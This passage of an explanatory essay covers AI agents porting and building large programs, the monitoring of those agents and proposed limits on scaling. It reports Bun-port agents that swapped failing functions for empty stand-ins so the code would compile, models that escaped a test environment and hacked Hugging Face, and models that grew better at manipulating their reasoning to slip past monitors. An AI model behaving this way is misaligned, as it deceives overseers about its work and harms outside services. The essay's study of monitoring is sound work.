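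This works only for mistakes the tests can detect. Suppose that 30 of the 500 steps are design decisions that no test checks, while tests catch 99% of the mistakes in the other 470. The chance of success then drops from 95% to about 71%, and those 30 steps cause most of the failures.

The assumptions are crude in both directions. A program can work with many mistakes in it, because many are harmless. But a design mistake makes later mistakes more likely, because an agent that starts from a bad structure will tend to write bad code around it.

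### Bun

The largest well-documented programs that agents produced in 2026 are mostly ports, which translate a program into another programming language while keeping what it does. A port avoids several of these difficulties. The old program serves as the specification, as Engineer's Codex points out, and its tests can often check the new one. The old design has also survived years of use. According to the same article, agents tend to miss behaviour hidden in the old system.

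Bun, a tool that runs and packages JavaScript programs, gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Until May 2026 it consisted mainly of 535,496 lines in the language Zig, and memory-handling mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Sumner, explains in detail how he used agents to move it to Rust. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

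Jarred Sumner made the main decisions before the agents wrote any Rust. He chose to port everything at once instead of piece by piece, and to follow the old architecture so closely that the result would read like a translation, which his team could still maintain. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and other agents challenged their proposals. Sumner reviewed the results and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

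At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote or fixed a piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, so that they would not simply accept it.

When the agents had translated all the files, none of the code worked. Sorting out the dependencies between parts of the program exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed one part at a time. Then they turned to Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Two days after the first run on the company's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the port began, every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the new code. The port cost about $165,000 in tokens at the prices outside customers pay. Sumner estimates that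 three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

The agents made 6,502 commits. Many were wrong, but the compiler, the tests and the reviewing agents caught most of the mistakes. If a single mistake had been enough to ruin the project, and each commit had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of success would have been about one in 10²⁸.

Sometimes the agents passed a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner noticed this while reading their output and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem stopped within hours.

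The agents did make some structural decisions. Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 crates, units that Rust compiles separately, to make it compile faster. Crates can't depend on each other in a circle, but parts of the Zig program did. While the port was under way, Sumner (2026) called layering the code to avoid this "one of the tricky things" about the port. He had agents decide where the affected code should go, write down their decisions and then move it. So agents can help to design the structure of a large program, at least when a person has set the goal and the compiler rejects circular dependencies.

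The port passed every test but still had at least 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one. In one, the Zig program stored long file names in blocks of 2,048, but the port used blocks of 64. A comment in the port said 64 was a placeholder until a later phase supplied the right value, but the 64 was still there after the merge. The smaller blocks cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit and crashed. Nobody had written a test for so many names, so the requirement existed only in the old code.

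Sumner says all 19 are fixed and that the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. He was assessing his own work with his employer's model, but outsiders can check that the port is in real use. In July Willison searched the installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it.

The port also kept the old design's weaknesses. About 4% of the Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler doesn't enforce its usual memory rules. Many of these blocks connect Bun to C and C++ libraries that it will keep using. Sumner expects the share to fall as his team reworks the code into a more natural Rust style. The team had not yet done some of the redesign that Rust made possible.

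### GitHub's Copilot runtime and other ports

GitHub was more cautious. Its Copilot runtime, a harness like the one in Codex, manages sessions, runs tools and calls models for several of the company's products. Toub (2026), the engineer who led the runtime's port from TypeScript to Rust, judged in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size had not been affordable before agents.

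GitHub's team wanted programs in six languages to be able to embed the Copilot runtime without the separate software that TypeScript needs. It ported the runtime to Rust one component at a time. The work took 128 pull requests over 14.5 weeks, with automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub shipped 135 releases in the meantime, so users were running some of the new components while others were still in TypeScript. This gave the team a chance to find a hidden fault in one component before building the next on top of it.

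The result was more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Engineer's Codex reports that Stephen Toub estimated the work cost about $120,000 in tokens and took roughly three weeks of his time, and that he thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

GitHub promoted the migration as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this only narrowly true, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other languages. He adds that no human read all of the code. At 500 lines an hour, reading 800,000 lines would take 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks. The team had to rely on tests and partial reviews, which is easier to justify when an old program shows what the new one should do.

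In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times faster when run as a separate process and 6 to 21 times faster when run inside another program. Agents wrote most of the code, but people made the structural choice that the extra speed of running inside another program depends on.

A port can also change a program's structure drastically. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) used a language model to translate the command-line version of Codex from 648,000 lines of Rust in 65 crates to 41,000 lines of Python in 28 modules. Scores on public benchmarks for agents guided the revisions. These scores measure whether the new program completes the benchmarks' tasks, so a feature that no task uses could disappear without lowering them. They also don't directly measure how easy the 28 modules are to maintain.

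The essay *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* discusses a Microsoft job ad that set a target of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". It calls the idea that a few engineers could use AI to modernise a system of several million lines in months "dangerously naive". The 11-day port of Bun makes the raw pace look realistic, but Bun had an excellent test suite and its creator ran the port. Old systems in government and finance often have neither advantage.

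Porting does make the choice of programming language less permanent. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded from Bun that languages used to lock a project in but increasingly don't. If agents can translate a program in under two weeks, a project can now recover from choosing the wrong language, though the mistake is still expensive.

### Programs built from nothing

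A new program has no old version to copy. OpenAI's *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes how three of the company's engineers started in August 2025 with an empty code repository and a rule that people would write none of the code by hand. After five months, the team had grown to seven and Codex, running GPT-5, had produced about a million lines, including the product, its infrastructure and its documentation. The team shipped the product and estimated that building it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

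That estimate has the same weakness as Pachocki's estimate of a week, since nobody built the product by hand for comparison. The volume of code is still remarkable. Five months have about 105 working days, so the team averaged 1,400 to 3,200 lines per engineer per day, depending on when the other four joined. Reading all of it at 500 lines an hour would have taken each engineer about three to six hours a day.

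The engineers did much of the design themselves. They decided what the product should do, set up the environment the agents worked in, and built feedback loops so the agents could detect when something was wrong. OpenAI's slogan for this was "Humans steer, agents execute." The project is strong evidence that agents can build a large new program under such direction, but it does little to show that they could have chosen the structure alone. Five months is also a short time for the problems caused by a bad structure to appear.

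OpenAI published the account on 11 February 2026, five weeks before Heaven's article. Pachocki had presumably heard of the project, since his own company had built it with its own tool, but he still would not let AI design a whole complex system. His refusal is consistent with the project, because the engineers had also kept that part of the work.

The developer of k10s, who abandoned his program because the AI kept getting the architecture wrong, now also does the design himself. He had far fewer resources than OpenAI's team, so comparing the two cases doesn't show how much difference it makes who does the design. But even if an agent can extend a program every day, its owner can end up no longer wanting to maintain it.

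### What happens inside a large old codebase

In May 2025, Microsoft's .NET team began letting GitHub's Copilot Coding Agent propose changes to dotnet/runtime, the core of the .NET programming platform and a large program that people had designed long before. The team tracked how the agent did and published *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026) three days after Heaven's article, so it covers roughly the tools available when Pachocki described his limit.

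The agent made 878 pull requests, and the team merged 535. According to the summary on daily.dev, its success rate was 84.7% for cleaning up and removing code but only 54.5% for improving performance. It did well on mechanical tasks with clear boundaries and struggled with architectural judgement. OpenAI's researchers similarly found that agents were far better at watching training runs than at writing inference code.

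The success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team gave the agent proper instructions for setting up the project. Better models may explain some of the increase, but it suggests that a good part of the early failure came from missing information. If so, teams can improve agents' work by writing down more of what they know. That should help with design too, though only with requirements somebody already knows.

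Nearly two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, but an agent that misunderstands what a function should do may write a test that expects the wrong result. The test then passes because of the bug and will fail when a programmer later corrects the function.

A merge shows that a reviewer accepted a change, but may reveal little about how easy the program will be to maintain. Microsoft also looked at reverts, merged changes that the team later undid, but cautioned that its figures didn't cover all the later effects on quality. If an agent puts a useful function in the wrong part of the program, the team may never revert it, but each later change nearby takes a little longer. To measure that, the team would have to compare, over a period of years, how much work similar changes take in code that agents wrote and code that people wrote.

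### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI, the research group whose six phases OpenAI borrowed, has tested AI on work that no program can easily score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, drafting short research articles and planning research projects. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. In an earlier attempt in February, one of its researchers tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them.

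In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later Hong (2026) reported that none of six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

A model can therefore meet most of a list of requirements and still produce work that an employer wouldn't accept. Similarly, a training framework that meets most of its requirements but can't recover from a failed chip is unusable for long runs.

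On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A good designer compares several structures and drops the weaker ones, so an agent that settles on its first idea and then overrates it will be poor at design even if it writes excellent code. These habits may also weaken reviews like Sumner's, in which agents judge other agents' work. Reviewers of a new design would have much less to compare it against than Sumner's reviewers, who had the old program.

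The test is small, and none of its results directly measures how well AI designs software systems. But it covers several kinds of work that depend on judgement and used models from eight months after Pachocki's interview.

### How far the limit had moved by December 2026

Pachocki's limit may well be out of date. He described it before the Bun and GitHub ports, which used agents on programs of more than half a million lines, and the models have improved a great deal since. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks, placed it in a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) also found that these capabilities were getting harder to measure, so published tests may miss some of the progress.

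Other evidence from the autumn is less favorable. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including software engineering, chip design and recursive self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering. Each field had about 19 tasks on average, so the result for any one field can easily be misleading. Early testers' verdicts can also be misleading, because they choose their own tasks. Latent Space tested an earlier version of the model, so the two verdicts don't strictly contradict each other.

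The projects are better evidence than either. In the Bun port, Sumner kept the old architecture and decided how to divide the code. GitHub's engineers decided to move away from TypeScript and replace one component at a time. OpenAI's team specified its new product and built the environment the agents worked in. In each case people made the main structural decisions, and agents then did more work than would have seemed plausible two years earlier.

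Agents can now do much more of the work of translating a large system, or of building one to a person's specification. They can also settle smaller questions of structure when a compiler or a test suite exposes bad answers. For a new system whose requirements are still unclear, the evidence from December supports much the same caution that Pachocki expressed in March. It doesn't prove that agents would fail, because Sumner and the others were responsible for programs that many people use, and so had good reasons to keep the main decisions whatever the agents could do.

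Cheap rewriting may also make the limit matter less. If a port takes 11 days and $165,000, a company can let an agent design a system, use it for a few months and replace it if the design turns out badly. That is reasonable for a website or an internal tool, but much riskier for a training framework, because a bad design can distort months of experiments, and agents can't recover those by rewriting the code in a few weeks.

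## What Pachocki has said since, and how the agents' work is checked

When Pachocki typed his code in Vim, he read every line as he wrote it. Someone who directs several agents can read only some of what they write, and has to trust tests, reviews by other models and monitoring software for the rest. In March 2026 Pachocki was looking forward to whole research labs made up of such agents. By September he was warning that one of the main ways to monitor agents was becoming less reliable, and he wanted AI companies to slow down.

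### Checking code that nobody typed

Tests and reviews check what an agent produces. Suppose the agents make 100 mistakes in a day and tests catch 80 of them. If a reviewing agent catches 80% of the remaining 20, four get through. But a reviewer that runs on the same model may share the misunderstandings of the agent that did the work. If it catches only a quarter of the 20, 15 get through, and the person in charge can't easily tell whether four or 15 mistakes remain.

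Monitoring covers how the agent worked. An agent could delete a colleague's files to make room for its own output and still deliver a flawless script for the text-order experiment. The script would pass every test, and a reviewer who saw only the script would approve it.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which is a problem for a job that runs from Friday to Sunday. It trained a model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the agent's work as a whole instead of one action at a time. If the agent seems to be getting around a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue.

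Any such monitor will raise false alarms. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, one of them contains a serious violation, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others. People would receive about 100 false alarms for each real one and would probably stop taking them seriously. A second, more expensive check that cleared 95% of the false alarms would leave about five a day for a person to look into.

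### The July incident and the pause in training

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after a serious failure in July 2026. Its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

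Altman told TIME that the decision was not about a single incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* repeats his remarks that OpenAI's most capable models had advanced faster than the company expected and had shown "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring. Earlier monitoring focused on the work OpenAI considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. Now detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another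 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Although that is quick for people, an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in an hour.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers, which leaves fewer chips for experiments. When OpenAI published these details on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI's automated investigators also look for attempts to defeat the safeguards. If an agent weakened its own monitoring and then denied it, staff couldn't find out what had happened by asking the agent, so they would need records that it can't change.

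### "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki (2026) wrote in his 6 September essay *An Alien Mind* that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. OpenAI announced its research intern the same day.

Pachocki thinks AI has become more capable mainly because companies train it on larger computers, and that new algorithms are largely discoveries made along the way. Labs with more access to chips also tend to make more progress on algorithms. He calls automated research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute", because a lab could then use its chips to do the research as well as to train the models.

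Two months later, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which fits this expectation. But the evidence linking chips to better algorithms comes from years when people chose the experiments. The link could weaken if agents run far more experiments and choose them badly, and the models in Epoch AI's test tended to settle for their first attempts.

Pachocki is less sure that these systems will behave well. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed", and researchers can't fully describe how a trained model works. Nobody can read an agent the way a programmer can read the code it wrote.

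Alignment research aims to get AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Pachocki sees generalisation as the main difficulty, because a model that behaves well in situations like those in its training may behave differently in new ones. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for following a written set of principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This can work very well in the average case, but it depends on which situations the training covered. He writes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training.

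Developers can also train a model on texts chosen to encourage good behaviour. But if they then train it hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, the model can learn to adapt its good-sounding reasoning to fit the goal. Something similar happened on a small scale in the Bun port, where agents that had to make the code compile replaced faulty functions with empty ones.

### Reading the model's reasoning

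OpenAI has mainly tried to notice such failures by monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that models write before they act. It tries to base rewards in training only on the outcome, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in their reasoning.

Suppose the agent in the text-order experiment loads only a tenth of the texts because loading them all takes too long. A monitor can catch this if the agent writes it down while reasoning. Otherwise, the researcher may see only two plausible curves.

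Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Agents increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. The models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing it out.

He hopes to make the written reasoning more reliable and to train monitors with direct access to a model's internals. In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz considers him more optimistic about this than many others are, and points out that he leaves out other possible causes, such as changes to the models' architecture. The detectors OpenAI introduced in August already inspect internal activity, so they don't depend entirely on what the model writes. They could still miss misbehaviour their developers didn't anticipate.

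### Warning about AI while building it

Pachocki concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs share safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

He also returned to the concentration of power, which he had raised with Heaven in March. He writes that "a few people operating a large computer" will be able to do work that once took thousands of experts. OpenAI's researchers already manage groups of agents, and this would be the same arrangement on a far larger scale. A handful of people with obedient agents would not be checked by thousands of employees who could object to a bad order or report it.

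These warnings are hard to reconcile with his job. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, notes that Pachocki called for a slowdown on the day OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds his argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) asks how OpenAI could trust an automated researcher to solve alignment if it can't reliably monitor that researcher. It adds that when someone argues both that he must be fastest and that everyone should slow down, only the first will happen.

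Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defence, because aligned AI could secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He says OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he does not conclude that the whole field should speed up. He thinks labs should strengthen alignment and monitoring as AI improves, and coordinate to slow down when necessary.

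His position is consistent if each lab would prefer that all of them slow down but fears falling behind if it does so alone. But every lab can say this, so until there is an agreement, labs can use the argument to justify almost any speed. The argument also leaves open Huxiu's question about trusting the automated researcher. People could check some of its work, such as a mathematical proof or a repaired security flaw, without trusting the system that produced it. It would be much harder to check a claim that the next model will behave well in untested situations.

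Pachocki also promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. OpenAI's actions over the summer are some evidence of what that means in practice. On 7 August, it imposed extra restrictions on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI says the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. By these figures, the total in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%.

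The restrictions kept Astra out of less secure environments, as intended, but barely reduced the amount of training OpenAI did. A general slowdown would have to limit the total amount of training or how capable the resulting models may become.

### The perplexity proposal

In November Pachocki proposed a measure on which labs could base such a limit. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes researchers' alarm at the time, after METR's report on Anthropic and an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki also warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

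Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next token of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that it is as uncertain as if it had to guess among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. If the model gives the correct tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

The researcher in the text-order experiment could plot this number for her two models.

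Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most methods in modern AI build on an ability that models gain by learning to predict a very large body of text. If so, a lab that tracks perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is tracking the source of the model's other abilities. Perplexity would also reflect gains that a limit on chips does not account for, such as when agents discover a more efficient way to train and a lab can build a much better model with the same chips. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures, although they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

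Labs can't compare their numbers directly, however, because their models divide text into different tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 4 and about 5.7. Labs can remove this difference by averaging over characters instead of tokens. They would still have to agree on a test text that no model had seen in training and that didn't favour one lab's data.

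Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the numbers would be useful even if labs could compare only their own successive models. Those comparisons would show whether a lab was speeding up, but setting one limit for all labs requires numbers that are comparable across labs.

He also objects that perplexity measures only pretraining. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, because most of the progress in between came from reasoning and other later training. Pachocki gave up typing all his code during those years, so a limit based on perplexity alone could have missed the improvement in coding that changed his mind.

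O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that perplexity can't show what an agent will do with access to real systems, so he would test how agents behave in isolated environments. Pachocki's proposal partly meets this objection because, by O'Shei's account, it would make further scaling depend on safety and control benchmarks. Perplexity would determine when a lab has to run those tests, and the lab could continue scaling only if the results were good enough. Labs would have to repeat the tests after the later training that turns a text predictor into an agent, to catch progress that perplexity misses.
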